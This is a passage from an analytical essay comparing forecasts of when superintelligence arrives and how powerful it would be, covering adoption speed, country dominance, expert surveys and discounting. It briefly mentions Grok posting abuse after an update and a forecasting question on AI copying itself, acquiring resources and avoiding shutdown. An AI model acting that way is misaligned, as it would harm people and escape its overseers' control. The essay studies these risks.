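Narayanan and Kapoor think society will absorb advanced AI over decades. They distinguish four stages: the invention of AI methods, the development of useful products, adoption (the decision to use a product), and diffusion (its spread through society). Each stage takes time, so a jump in capability doesn't immediately change the economy.

Their main precedent is electricity. For nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electric power had little visible effect on productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little efficiency from electrification until they redesigned whole factories around production lines, gave workers more autonomy and changed how they hired and trained them.

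Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor collected about 50 applications that predict how individuals will behave or fare, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most used decades-old statistical methods. They also describe a tool that the health software company Epic built to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in Epic's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly relied on diagnoses that doctors had already made.

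AI also has to learn some things from the world itself, which takes time. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice and correction, but this took more than two decades because developers could put cars into harder traffic only after the cars had proved safe in easier traffic. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay applies the same reasoning to dangerous AI, arguing that a system will have to handle minor decisions well before anyone trusts it with major ones, and that one that misreads its instructions will fail at the minor ones first.

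Slow adoption gives people time to build what Narayanan and Kapoor call resilience, a society's capacity to deal with harm. They want many separate defences, so that no single failure is disastrous. Against fraudulent emails, for example, they would rely on mail filters, secure browsers and trained staff rather than on an AI's refusal to write them. Some of their proposals, such as early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers, would help however AI turns out. They admit that others, such as encouraging companies to release open models, might make a superintelligence harder to control.

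They exclude military AI and don't try to describe what comes after the decades of adoption, so their argument covers only part of the question of a distant superintelligence. In the joint essay for Asterisk, they expect people to outperform the best AIs at many jobs for at least the next fifty years. If superintelligence arrives after that, it will enter an economy that people have already rebuilt around AI.

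A superintelligence could then spread much faster after 2080, perhaps because organisations would already have slowly adopted weaker AI. Once a factory has wiring and a layout designed for electric machines, its owner can install a better motor in a day. Similarly, a hospital that has spent twenty years fitting AI into its work might receive a far more capable model as a routine software update. Safety rules could still hold the update back, but the hospital would not need another twenty years to reorganise.

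### The reply, and the evidence from 2026

The AI Futures Project replies that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious users, while the most aggressive ones determine the pace of adoption. In one study, 76 per cent of doctors said they used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their institutions, even though hospitals may be slow to buy a sepsis tool. Another study found that the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 per cent in a year. The project attributes this to language models being general and somewhat like human assistants, which lets people start using them without any special system.

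It also cites a 2025 incident at the social network X, in which an update led Grok, the site's built-in AI, to call itself "MechaHitler" and post abuse for hours. X briefly withdrew Grok, then restored it, and millions of people kept asking it factual questions. This is some evidence against the idea that an AI has to prove itself in minor roles before people rely on it. The incident also shows how quickly a new version can reach users who have already adopted the old one.

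The surveys of doctors and legal professionals date from around 2024, and their figures don't show how much each person used AI. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to measure how much people use it. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. The AI Futures Project answers that hours are a poor guide to importance, since an official could base a major policy on a single conversation. Both points seem right. Hours of use are a reasonable guide to AI's effect on productivity, but we can learn little from them about who relies on AI for important decisions.

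More persuasively, the project expects AI to become powerful mainly through adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces. An AI company can use a new model in its own research immediately, so a software-based intelligence explosion could happen while hospitals were still testing the previous year's model. The project concedes that AI will face more barriers in industry, especially where it needs robots and rebuilt factories, but expects AI to help overcome them, partly by influencing officials to cut red tape.

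Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of this. In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they say that an attacker can do harm without going through the slow process by which organisations adopt AI. They apply their slow-adoption argument to jobs and economic growth, and base their case for safety from misuse on resilience, which they say governments have neglected.

Each side's claims fit the 2026 evidence from the places it considers important. In the same essay, Kapoor and Narayanan cite the journalist Derek Thompson, who found that economic growth was average, unemployment was below 5 per cent, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had looked vulnerable to automation. Change was much faster inside the AI companies, as the jump in OpenAI's own use of AI coding shows.

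Ordinary growth figures in 2026 can't settle the dispute, because both sides predicted them. In their joint essay, the two sides agree that AI will behave like a normal technology until developers have "strong AGI", meaning systems that can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and more cheaply. They also agree that if developers built and deployed such systems within a decade, the results would not be normal at all. They disagree about whether this could happen so soon, and a calm labour market before it happens is little evidence either way.

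Adoption figures are also a poor measure of capability, because a company can leave a very capable system unused or use a weak one all day. In May 2026, Google claimed that a team of its AI agents had built a whole operating system for about $900. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues criticised the claim because Google had not published the code and the supposed "single prompt" ran to thousands of lines. But they accepted that agents can now work on some tasks for very long periods without getting stuck. A superintelligence could exist for some time before its effects showed up in economic statistics.

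### The chance that one country dominates

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for one actor to gain control over all the others. Taylor and MacAskill each estimated how likely a country is to get one, depending on when AI research becomes fully automated. Both assumed that AI itself does not take over, so their estimates concern people who use AI to dominate other people.

| Judgement | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
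|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill: some country gains a decisive advantage | 90% | 75% | 60% |
| MacAskill: the United States, not China, wins the race to AGI | 95% | 80% | 50% |
| Taylor: the United States gains a decisive advantage | 85% | 55% | 35% |
| Taylor: China gains a decisive advantage | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| Taylor: a coup in the United States, if it is dominant | 22% | 10% | 7% |

MacAskill's figures support the idea that power will be more evenly spread in a later world, but Taylor's support it only weakly. She puts the combined chance that one of the two countries dominates at 95 per cent for 2027 and 85 per cent for both 2035 and 2045. In her view, a delay from 2035 to 2045 changes which country is likely to dominate but not the chance that one of them will.

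Forethought expects the American lead to shrink because Chinese companies may catch up and China may learn to make advanced chips itself. It also suggests that a late intelligence explosion is more likely to depend on chip production, and that China may be better at expanding its industry quickly.

Taylor's falling coup risk has a similar complication. She thinks a slower takeoff and a better-prepared world would make a coup in a dominant United States less likely. But she puts the chance of extreme concentration of power at about 50 per cent if China is dominant. By this she means that fewer than twenty people control nearly all the world's resources. For 2027, the two routes combine as follows:

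0.85 × 0.22 + 0.10 × 0.50 ≈ 0.24

She puts the overall risk of such concentration at 24 per cent for 2027, 20 per cent for 2035 and 25 per cent for 2045. MacAskill puts it at about 20, 14 and 20 per cent. Both therefore expect the risk to fall and then rise, even though Taylor's estimate of coup risk in the United States falls throughout.

All these numbers are guesses. Taylor and MacAskill call their work a rough research note, say that its simplifying assumptions are too strong, and say that on another day they might have ranked the three dates differently by how good the future would be. The estimates also depend on their view that later takeoffs will probably be slower. If decades of accumulated chips made a takeoff in 2045 sudden, one side might gain a decisive advantage before the other noticed, as they think could happen in 2027. The chance of dominance also can't keep falling at the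 same rate for long. At MacAskill's rate of 15 points a decade, it would reach zero in 2085, which he doesn't suggest.

### Transformation without a dominant system

Superintelligence can still change the world enormously if no country or system gains a decisive advantage. No single factory or steam engine dominated the industrial revolution, but machines now do far more physical work than all humans combined. In the joint Asterisk essay, even Narayanan and Kapoor expect that AI could eventually do the same for most cognitive work. LawAI, an institute that studies AI law, defines transformative AI as AI that causes a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, and a thousand evenly matched systems could meet that definition.

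Suppose ten countries each have a superintelligence of equal strength, and each uses it to make its economy grow by 20 per cent a year. After twenty years, each economy is 38 times as large. None of the countries has gained power over the others, but people in all ten live in a world as unfamiliar as ours would be to someone from 1700.

A country could also lead in one respect and lag in others. The research organisation RAND divides the competition over AI into five races: to develop AGI, gain military power from AI, adopt it throughout the economy, dominate the global AI market and manage its risks. The country that built the first superintelligence in 2080 might not be the most powerful if it had fewer robots than its neighbour, or an army that didn't trust the new system.

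This kind of balance would not necessarily make the change slower or safer. A country with no serious rival could introduce superintelligence gradually and keep it away from weapons. Ten equal rivals would each have a reason to use it everywhere as soon as possible, because any that waited might fall behind.

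## How forecasts of the date and of the power go together

Taylor and MacAskill took one milestone and imagined it arriving in three different years. Most forecasters instead read a description of a system and say when they expect it to arrive. The date they give depends on how capable the described system must be. A distant date can mean that someone expects slow progress, or that they have a more powerful system in mind.

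### Three questions on Metaculus

Metaculus has separate forecasts for "weakly general" AI and "general" AI. In the second half of 2026, the median forecast was September 2027 for weakly general AI and November 2030 for general AI. Forecasters were also less sure when general AI would arrive. The middle half of their probability covered about three years for weakly general AI (September 2026 to November 2029) and eight and a half years for general AI (March 2028 to October 2036).

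A single software system must pass a set of established tests to count as weakly general. Metaculus' *When will the first artificial general intelligence system be devised* presents this as a somewhat lower bar than matching humans in an adversarial test. According to Longterm Wiki's summary, the full version requires a system to pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell the machine from a person, score highly in general knowledge and programming, and complete robotics tasks that include assembling a model car. A system that did all desk work better than any human would still not qualify if it couldn't control a robot well enough to build the car.

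For a third question, forecasters estimated how long after weak AGI the first superintelligence would arrive. The median answer was 28 months, and the middle half of answers ranged from about 8 months to nearly ten years. Adding 28 months to September 2027 gives January 2030. Taken literally, the forecasts put superintelligence ten months before the median date for "general" AI, a less capable system.

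This has plausible explanations. Only 357 people answered the question about superintelligence, compared with about 1,900 for general AI, and medians of lopsided forecasts don't add up exactly. Some forecasters may also expect superintelligence to exist for a while before anyone builds capable robotic hands for it. Still, quoting only one of the three dates would misrepresent what Metaculus forecasters expect, and when.

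The platform also has forecasts of AI's effects five years after AGI arrives. The median forecast is 7.4 per cent a year for world economic growth, from 35 forecasters, and about 40 per cent for the share of Americans in work, from 28. At 7.4 per cent, the world economy would double in a little under ten years. That is faster than it has ever grown for long, but modest for a technology that other forecasters compare to a god. The 168 people who estimated the chance of human extinction within the same five years put it at 1 per cent. These groups are small, but their answers suggest that many people who expect AGI soon don't expect it to be overwhelmingly powerful soon afterwards.

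### Every task and every occupation

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the best-known survey of AI researchers, includes two questions that seem to draw a similar contrast. The survey covered 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023. Some estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) would be feasible, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This is a higher bar than human-level AI because it includes physical work and requires machines to cost less than people. Others estimated when machines would be able to carry out every occupation better and more cheaply, which the survey calls "full automation of labour".

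Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the group repeated the survey in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026. The table gives the year by which the combined forecast reached a 50 per cent chance.

| Year of survey | Every task (HLMI) | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
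| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should also be able to do every occupation. The two milestones therefore require nearly the same power, yet respondents forecast them more than half a century apart.

Grace and colleagues don't know why the occupations question drew later dates than the tasks question, but they offer some possible explanations. People who answered the occupations question had just estimated dates for automating the work of truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and had named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking through hard cases may have made them more cautious. Only people who answered the tasks question were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. And although the occupations question was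 about when replacing workers would become feasible, some respondents may have pictured employers actually replacing them, which takes longer.

The form of the question also affected the forecasts. Half the respondents received three probabilities and supplied a year for each, while the other half received three dates and supplied probabilities. The first group gave HLMI a 50 per cent chance of arriving within 17 years, and the second group within 34 years. Grace and colleagues weighted the two forms equally, so the headline figure of 2047 falls between about 2040 and about 2057. They don't know which form is more accurate.

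Respondents also expected AI to need 27 years to solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, three years longer than they gave it to outperform people at everything. One can reconcile the two forecasts, since human workers seldom solve such problems either, but they don't suggest that respondents had a consistent picture of a future system. The AI Futures Project takes the framing effects as a sign that most experts haven't thought much about forecasting AGI, which seems fair.

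There are further reasons for caution about the 2024 dates. About a tenth of the 19,874 researchers invited replied, and 1,580 remained after the organisers removed people they had invited by mistake. According to Portfolio, the organisers think researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences the survey draws its names from. The answers were 21 months old when they appeared, so they predate the AI developments of 2025 and 2026.

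### Short timelines to milder systems

Forecast dates can differ because of wording alone, or because people mean different things by the same word. In Planned Obsolescence, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra suggests that people with the shortest timelines, of a year or two, are disproportionately likely to be forecasting a milder kind of "AGI". This makes them seem to believe in a very slow takeoff, because they count the time to radical superintelligence from an earlier starting point.

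Suppose one forecaster expects AGI in 2028 and another expects it in 2045, but the first means a program that can do most office work and the second means one that could run an economy without people. The first forecaster might not expect the second kind of system until 2060, and would then have the longer timeline for it despite seeming to have the shorter one.

Cotra gives no data for her claim about who forecasts what, but a small survey by the publication Cybernews is consistent with it. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that in October 2026, 22.3 per cent of 103 researchers thought that AGI already existed. The survey defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Only 5.9 per cent thought that superintelligence existed, which the survey defined as considerably exceeding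 the best human experts. So roughly one researcher in six believed that AGI had arrived without superintelligence. These researchers have the shortest possible timeline to AGI, but the system they have in mind is only as powerful as those anyone can already use.

The pattern has well-known exceptions. In January 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo also has short timelines, and SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports his view that a superintelligence would have almost divine power and that probably nobody would control it. Views like his are one reason we can infer little from a short timeline alone about what else a person expects.

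To avoid the problem of vocabulary, Cotra proposes measuring takeoff by its effect on physical technology, such as batteries, materials and spacecraft. She asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, these fields would make per calendar year if AI could do all their scientists' intellectual work in mid-2028. On what she calls the classic fast view, AI becomes vastly superhuman within months and then invents in weeks or days what would have taken people centuries. On the slow view, AI first has to automate the physical side of its own production, so the same transformation takes years. She suspects that most sceptics about extreme risk expect AI to speed up research only modestly, or even just to keep it from slowing down.

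All three groups could agree on 2028 and still disagree about almost everything that matters. Cotra fixed the date to show this, but adds that in reality people who expect a slower takeoff probably also expect full automation of science to come later.

### Expected power after human-level AI

A few surveys have asked about power independently of the date. The earliest sizeable one, *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025), asked four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 to suppose that high-level machine intelligence exists at some point. It defined this as a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human, a much lower bar than that of Grace and colleagues. The median respondent gave a 10 per cent chance that machines would greatly surpass humans in most professions within two years of that point, and a 75 per cent chance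 that they would do so within thirty years.

AI Impacts, the organisation behind Grace and colleagues' work, includes similar questions in its survey. *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that these questions have stayed nearly identical from edition to edition. In the 2022 edition, respondents assumed that HLMI would exist at some point. Their median chance that machines would be vastly better than humans at all professions was 10 per cent within two years of that point and 60 per cent within thirty. Their median chance of a dramatic speed-up in technological progress, for instance tenfold, was higher, at 20 per cent within two years and 80 per cent within thirty.

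The typical researcher expected superintelligence to arrive decades after human-level AI. The Metaculus forecast is only 28 months, even though its question starts from a weaker system, which should make the interval longer. Much of the difference probably comes from who answered. Metaculus forecasters chose to spend time on the subject, while AI Impacts contacted researchers who had published on any topic in AI.

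AI Impacts also asked respondents directly about the argument for an intelligence explosion. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reproduces the wording, in which the explosion speeds up technological progress in general within five years. A slight majority in 2023 thought the argument had at least about an even chance of being broadly right. That is hard to reconcile with only a 10 per cent chance of superintelligence within two years, but not impossible, because five years is longer and much faster research would not necessarily produce machines that are vastly better at every profession.

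These questions all concern what happens after the milestone "at some point", so respondents gave one answer to cover every possible arrival date. It would be easy to ask half of them to suppose HLMI arrives in 2030 and the other half to suppose it arrives in 2080. Comparing their answers about the two years after arrival would directly measure whether researchers think a later arrival means a slower or faster rise in power.

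### Extinction with and without a time limit

Estimates of extinction risk are a rough guide to expected power, since a weak system could hardly wipe out or permanently subdue humanity. But someone who gives a low estimate may still expect an enormously powerful system that does what people want.

In 2023, AI Impacts worded its question three ways and gave each wording to a different random group. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes the general wording, which is about "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

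| Wording in 2023 | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, with no time limit | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI, with no time limit | 10% | 19.4% |

Limiting the question to a century hardly changed the answers. If respondents took the wording seriously, they saw little extra risk from systems that arrive more than a hundred years from now. In 2023 the same survey's combined forecast for the automation of every occupation didn't reach 50 per cent until 2116, so a good deal of AI's development would happen late in that hundred-year period and after it.

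The last row gives a reason not to read too much into the wording. Extinction through loss of control of AI is one form of extinction from AI, so it can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general. Yet the median for loss of control was twice as high, probably because mentioning a specific mechanism made the outcome easier to imagine. If naming a cause can double the median, the small effect of a time limit may just mean that many respondents didn't think about time.

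The choice of sample can matter far more than the wording. The organisers of a public event at Harvard asked their audience a version of the general question, and the median answer before the event was in the 40 to 60 per cent range. People who attend a debate about AI and extinction aren't a random sample, and the organisers had also added the condition that AI development goes ahead "unimpeded".

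### Sceptics who expect powerful AI

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024), a study from the Forecasting Research Institute, found that the participants who were sceptical of extreme risk from AI mostly did not think powerful AI was far off or impossible. The study brought together 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about the risk, who were experts in the subject. Over several weeks they read each other's arguments, talked, and searched for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds.

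| Median estimate | Concerned | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| AI exceeds humans in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI causes severe harm to humanity within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

The two groups agreed that very capable AI would probably exist by 2100, but their estimates of the chance of catastrophe by then differed by a factor of more than 160. Their forecasts nearly agreed again when the period was extended to a thousand years.

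This looks like a belief in distant but powerful AI. The sceptics didn't think a slow arrival would leave AI harmless for good. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, they seem to have expected the effects to take much longer, with society adjusting on the way. But part of the jump from 0.12 to 30 per cent comes from the thousand-year question covering major falls in population and very low reported well-being as well as extinction. Someone could expect AI to make people miserable over centuries without expecting it ever to become powerful enough to kill everyone.

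Neither group moved much towards the other. One of the best questions they found was whether independent evaluators would discover, before 2030, that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would, in expectation, close only about one percentage point of the roughly 20-point gap. Most of the disagreement would therefore remain after several years of evidence about what AI can do. The study shows that some thoughtful forecasters hold this combination of views, but with 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed, it can't show how common the combination is.

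The Forecasting Research Institute now also runs a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *Introducing LEAP* reports that, in early results, the experts expected AI to have major effects on society by 2040 but disagreed widely about their speed and scale. Portfolio reports that the experts expect generative AI to assist with 18 per cent of American working hours by 2030, while the public expects 10 per cent. The median expert expects much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do.

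In late spring 2026, the institute asked the panel how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of the world's population, according to *Bloomberg* via Insider.gr. This wording has an advantage over "permanent and severe disempowerment" because it sets a definite level of harm, and people can more or less agree on whether such a catastrophe has happened.

Even a careful panel's results can be misdescribed. For one question about the pace of AI progress, panellists predicted how their colleagues would later judge it, and the institute at first presented the results as the probability of that progress. But if every panellist expects a quarter of the others to call progress "rapid", the average answer is 25 per cent even if nobody believes that most of the panel will call it rapid. The institute corrected the report after a critic pointed this out.

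### Do people with short timelines expect more powerful AI?

The obvious test is to ask the same people for a date and for a risk, and see whether the two go together. But a correlation could appear for an uninteresting reason. For someone who thinks only about the first superintelligence,

chance of catastrophe by 2100 = chance of arrival by 2100 × chance of catastrophe if it arrives

Suppose two people both think that superintelligence has a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe whenever it arrives. One gives it a 90 per cent chance of arriving by 2100, and the other gives it 30 per cent. Their estimates of the chance of catastrophe by 2100 are therefore 18 per cent and 6 per cent. The person who thinks early arrival is more likely gives the higher estimate, although both agree about how dangerous the system would be. A useful comparison therefore requires asking people what the consequences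 would be if superintelligence arrived, as Müller and Bostrom did.

The groups surveyed do show a link between an earlier date and a faster rise to superintelligence. Participants at a conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI) gave a 50 per cent chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2040, and a 90 per cent chance that superintelligence would follow within thirty years. For the group drawn from the most-cited AI researchers, the date was 2050 and the chance of superintelligence within thirty years of it was 50 per cent. People who choose to attend a conference on AGI may be more enthusiastic about every aspect of it, so the link needn't mean that the early date and the faster rise have a common cause in the technology. Some simulation models contain such a cause, but the people who answer surveys may or may not have it in mind.

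Changes over time within the AI Impacts survey show a less consistent pattern. Between 2022 and 2023, the combined forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years closer, while the median risk of extinction or disempowerment stayed at 5 per cent. Between 2023 and 2024, the date moved only five years closer, but the median risk doubled to 10 per cent. The doubling exaggerates the change in opinion, because people tend to answer in round numbers and a median can jump from one to the next. The mean rose only from 16.2 to 18.3 per cent.

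*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) found that its 111 AI experts instead fell into two clusters, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and one that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with basic ideas in AI safety. If this is the main division, two people could forecast the same arrival date but disagree about the outcome because they expect different kinds of machine. The institute's concerned and sceptical participants did roughly this. All these comparisons are between groups, though, so none shows whether an individual who moved their date forward would also raise their estimate of power.

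### Near and far

Construal level theory, developed by the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman, would explain a link in the other direction, with people imagining distant superintelligence as more extreme. The theory holds that people think about distant things more abstractly than near ones. For example, someone moving house thinks about starting a new life a year before the move, and about boxes and parking the day before. Distance in space, social distance and low probability should have the same effect as distance in time.

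On his blog, Robin Hanson applied this to forecasts. He argued that when people think about the distant future, they become too confident, rely on broad theories and trends, neglect detail and variation, and care less about feasibility. On this account, someone who imagines AI in 2028 thinks of data centres, software bugs and court cases, while someone who imagines it in 2128 thinks of a single godlike mind. The later system seems more powerful mainly because the person imagining it leaves out the obstacles.

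*The Effects of Psychological Distance on Abstraction* (Soderberg et al., 2015) combined 267 experiments on the theory and found a reliable, medium-sized effect. But journals are more likely to publish experiments that find an effect. After correcting for this, Maier and colleagues (2022) concluded that both the evidence and the size of the effect had been substantially overestimated.

In a large experiment, *Does Temporal Distance Influence Abstraction?*, Sánchez, Coleman and Ledgerwood (2021) avoided the problem by fixing their methods and analysis in advance. Participants thought about either the next day or a day one year away, then chose between concrete and abstract descriptions of everyday actions. Those who thought about the distant day chose more abstract descriptions, by 0.28 standard deviations. This means that a randomly chosen person from the distant group would choose more abstract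 descriptions than one from the near group about 58 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no effect.

The basic effect is probably real but small, and applying it to superintelligence requires several further steps. The experiment compared a day with a year, not a few years with a century, and choosing an abstract description of locking a door is quite different from expecting extreme power. The most extreme descriptions of superintelligence today also often come from people like Kokotajlo, who think it is close. Hanson's warning is still a useful check on one's own thinking. Anyone who finds a superintelligence of 2128 more impressive than one of 2028 can ask whether they have a reason, such as a century of accumulated chips, or have only stopped imagining what might go wrong for it.

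### Ord's case for broad timelines

In 2026 the philosopher Toby Ord argued that most people should have broad timelines rather than choose between short and long ones, with substantial probability both on arrival within a few years and on arrival many decades away.

He himself forecasts what he calls transformative AI, which would be powerful enough to take over the world if it had the wrong goals, and would at least double the speed of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038. His 80 per cent interval runs from about 3 to about 100 years, leaving a 10 per cent chance that it takes longer than a century.

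He argues partly from the fact that many intelligent and well-informed people, using evidence from different fields, have reached very different answers. Anyone who gives a narrow range of dates would have to be confident that nearly all the others are wrong. He adds that individual experts' forecasts are also broad, including those of people famous for short timelines. Kokotajlo's distribution for AI that at least matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks peaks in 2028, but he gives only a 27 per cent chance that it will arrive by then. His median is 2030, and he gives at least a 10 per cent chance that it will come after 2050.

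Ord thinks much of the apparent dispute comes from people describing different parts of similar distributions. His forecast is consistent both with one person's warning that AI could transform the world within three years and with another's view that it will more likely take ten or twenty.

Central estimates support him, because anyone who rebuilt their plans around each new one would have had to do so several times. The average forecast on Metaculus fell from about fifty years away to about five within half a decade. The AI Futures Project published a scenario set in 2027, then pushed back its median for the full automation of coding by three to five years. According to the title of its November 2026 update, which *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) lists among its references, the intelligence explosion will probably happen in 2027 after all.

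The argument from disagreement is weaker if Cotra is right that people with the shortest timelines often forecast milder systems, because part of the disagreement is then about what the terms mean. Suppose half the experts expect a weak form of AGI around 2029, the other half expect superintelligence around 2045, and all of them would accept both dates. Pooling their forecasts gives a range of at least sixteen years, although nobody disagrees. Ord is aware of this problem and states each forecaster's definition, but the different definitions still affect the pooled range. The range also depends on whose forecasts are counted. The AI Futures Project gives little weight to academics who, in its view, haven't thought hard about the subject, and someone who agreed would end up with a somewhat narrower range than Ord's.

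Ord argues that people who are uncertain about the date should plan for a range of dates rather than pick a convenient one. If volcanologists can't agree on whether a volcano will erupt this year or in ten years, the mayor of the town below needs an evacuation plan now and should also start on the earthworks that take a decade to build. By the same reasoning, an AI project that needs five years might lose between 20 and 50 per cent of its expected value because AI could arrive first, but it is still worth doing if it would otherwise achieve ten times as much as a quick one.

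Ord also separates intelligence from the ability to use it. He compares a new superintelligence to an exceptionally bright graduate, who would be the best candidate for any entry-level job but couldn't yet run a large company. Some skills depend on relationships, trust, and having lived through a business cycle or a crisis. He guesses that acquiring them could take six months to twenty years, depending on the job, and points out that no number of copies can experience events that haven't happened yet. A superintelligence built in 2080 might acquire these skills faster than one built in 2030 if weaker AI systems had by then spent fifty years in those jobs and left records it could learn from.

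## Whether a distant date lowers the expected impact

Expected impact depends on the arrival date as well as on power. Since nobody knows the date, we have to add up the possibilities for every year:

expected impact = the sum, over every year t, of (chance of arrival in year t × size of the impact if it arrives then × weight given to year t)

The chances of arrival at each date can add up to less than 100 per cent. The remainder is the chance that superintelligence never arrives, which adds nothing to the expected impact.

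A common weight for a future event is e^(−rt), where r is the annual discount rate and t is the number of years until it happens. At 1 per cent a year, an event 50 years away counts for about 61 per cent as much as the same event today, and one 100 years away for about 37 per cent. At 3 per cent, the figures are about 22 and 5 per cent.

Suppose a forecaster gives superintelligence a 50 per cent chance of arriving in ten years, a 30 per cent chance of arriving in 55 years and a 20 per cent chance of never arriving. The forecaster thinks its impact would be the same size, say 100, at either date.

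| Discount rate | Contribution of the early date | Contribution of the late date | Late date's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 | 30 | 38% |
| 1% | 45 | 17 | 28% |
| 3% | 37 | 6 | 13% |

If both systems were equally likely, the late one would have to be about 1.6 times as consequential as the early one to count as much at a rate of 1 per cent, and about 3.9 times at 3 per cent. Economic growth could produce a difference of about that size. If the world economy grows by 3 per cent a year, it will be nearly four times as large after those extra 45 years, so a superintelligence that doubled output would add nearly four times as much. The gain in welfare would be smaller, though, because an extra pound would do less for people who were already richer.

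Now suppose the early date passes without superintelligence arriving. The forecaster has 50 points of probability left, 30 on the late date and 20 on never, so the chance that it never arrives rises from 20 to 40 per cent. Even without discounting, the expected impact falls from 80 to 60.

### Counting the same danger twice

Civilisation might collapse before anyone builds superintelligence. The estimated probability of arrival should include this risk, because a civilisation that collapses in 2060 won't build superintelligence in 2080. Some people also use a higher discount rate because nobody may be around to enjoy a future benefit, but this counts the risk of collapse twice if the probability of arrival already includes it.

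If civilisation had a 1 per cent annual risk of collapse, a figure chosen only for illustration, it would have a 61 per cent chance of lasting 50 years. A forecaster who lowers the chance of arrival to reflect this risk, and then applies a 1 per cent annual discount rate for it, counts the risk twice. An arrival in 50 years then gets 37 per cent of its full weight instead of 61 per cent, as if it were a century away.

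When AI Impacts asked researchers to forecast when machines would beat people at every task, it told them to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Their forecasts therefore leave out the danger of such a disruption, and anyone who puts the dates into the expected impact formula still has to multiply by the chance that civilisation lasts that long.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom models each person's risk of dying separately and leaves it out of the discount rate to avoid counting it twice. The rate covers only "pure time preference", which means caring less about something just because it happens later.

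### Should later welfare count for less?

The good reasons to discount future money don't apply to welfare itself. People can invest a pound today and have more later, and an extra pound will matter less to them in 2080 if they are richer by then. But a year of pain in 2080 is as bad for the person who suffers it as a year of pain in 2030.

Pure time preference also has implications that few people would accept. At 3 per cent a year, saving one life today is worth as much as saving 20 lives a century from now, or about 3.3 million lives 500 years from now. At 1 per cent, one life today is worth as much as 3.3 million lives 1,500 years from now.

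Arguments for discounting often start from how people behave. In the LessWrong discussion of Bostrom's paper, one user pointed out that people are having fewer children and that political debate is almost entirely about the living. The user also cited a study by Schubert and colleagues in which participants did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked about it in the plainest way.

Another user, habryka, replied that governments plan decades ahead for the climate and centuries ahead for nuclear waste. He expects that almost any politician would be horrified if everyone became infertile, even if everyone alive stayed happy. He thinks politicians do care about the future, and that policy is short-sighted because the future is hard to predict. Bostrom answered that governments spend far more on the current population than on future generations, and often leave those generations with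 the debt.

Behaviour shows how much people care about the future, which may not be how much they ought to care. It also fits a simpler explanation than a discount rate. People may care most about themselves, their families and their compatriots, and less about all strangers. A stranger born in 2150 is hardly more remote in this sense than one born in 2100, yet a 3 per cent annual discount rate gives the stranger born in 2100 about four and a half times as much weight.

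A better argument for discounting is that there could be so many future people that, without it, their interests would always outweigh ours and each generation would have to sacrifice almost everything for the next. But a limit on how much morality can demand of anyone would also prevent this, without requiring us to treat later suffering as less bad.

People's impatience is also inconsistent. Bostrom gives the example of someone who resolves to swim and then balks at the cold water. A constant discount rate would have to be around 50 per cent a minute to explain this. He suggests that people could postpone superintelligence in the same way, deciding "not today" each time the launch date arrived.

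Whether a distant date lowers the expected impact depends partly on how much one discounts the future, which no discovery about AI will settle. For someone with no pure time preference, a later date matters only if it changes the probability that superintelligence arrives or the size of the change it brings. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, a 50-year delay alone reduces the expected impact by more than three quarters.

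### The cost of delay if all future people count

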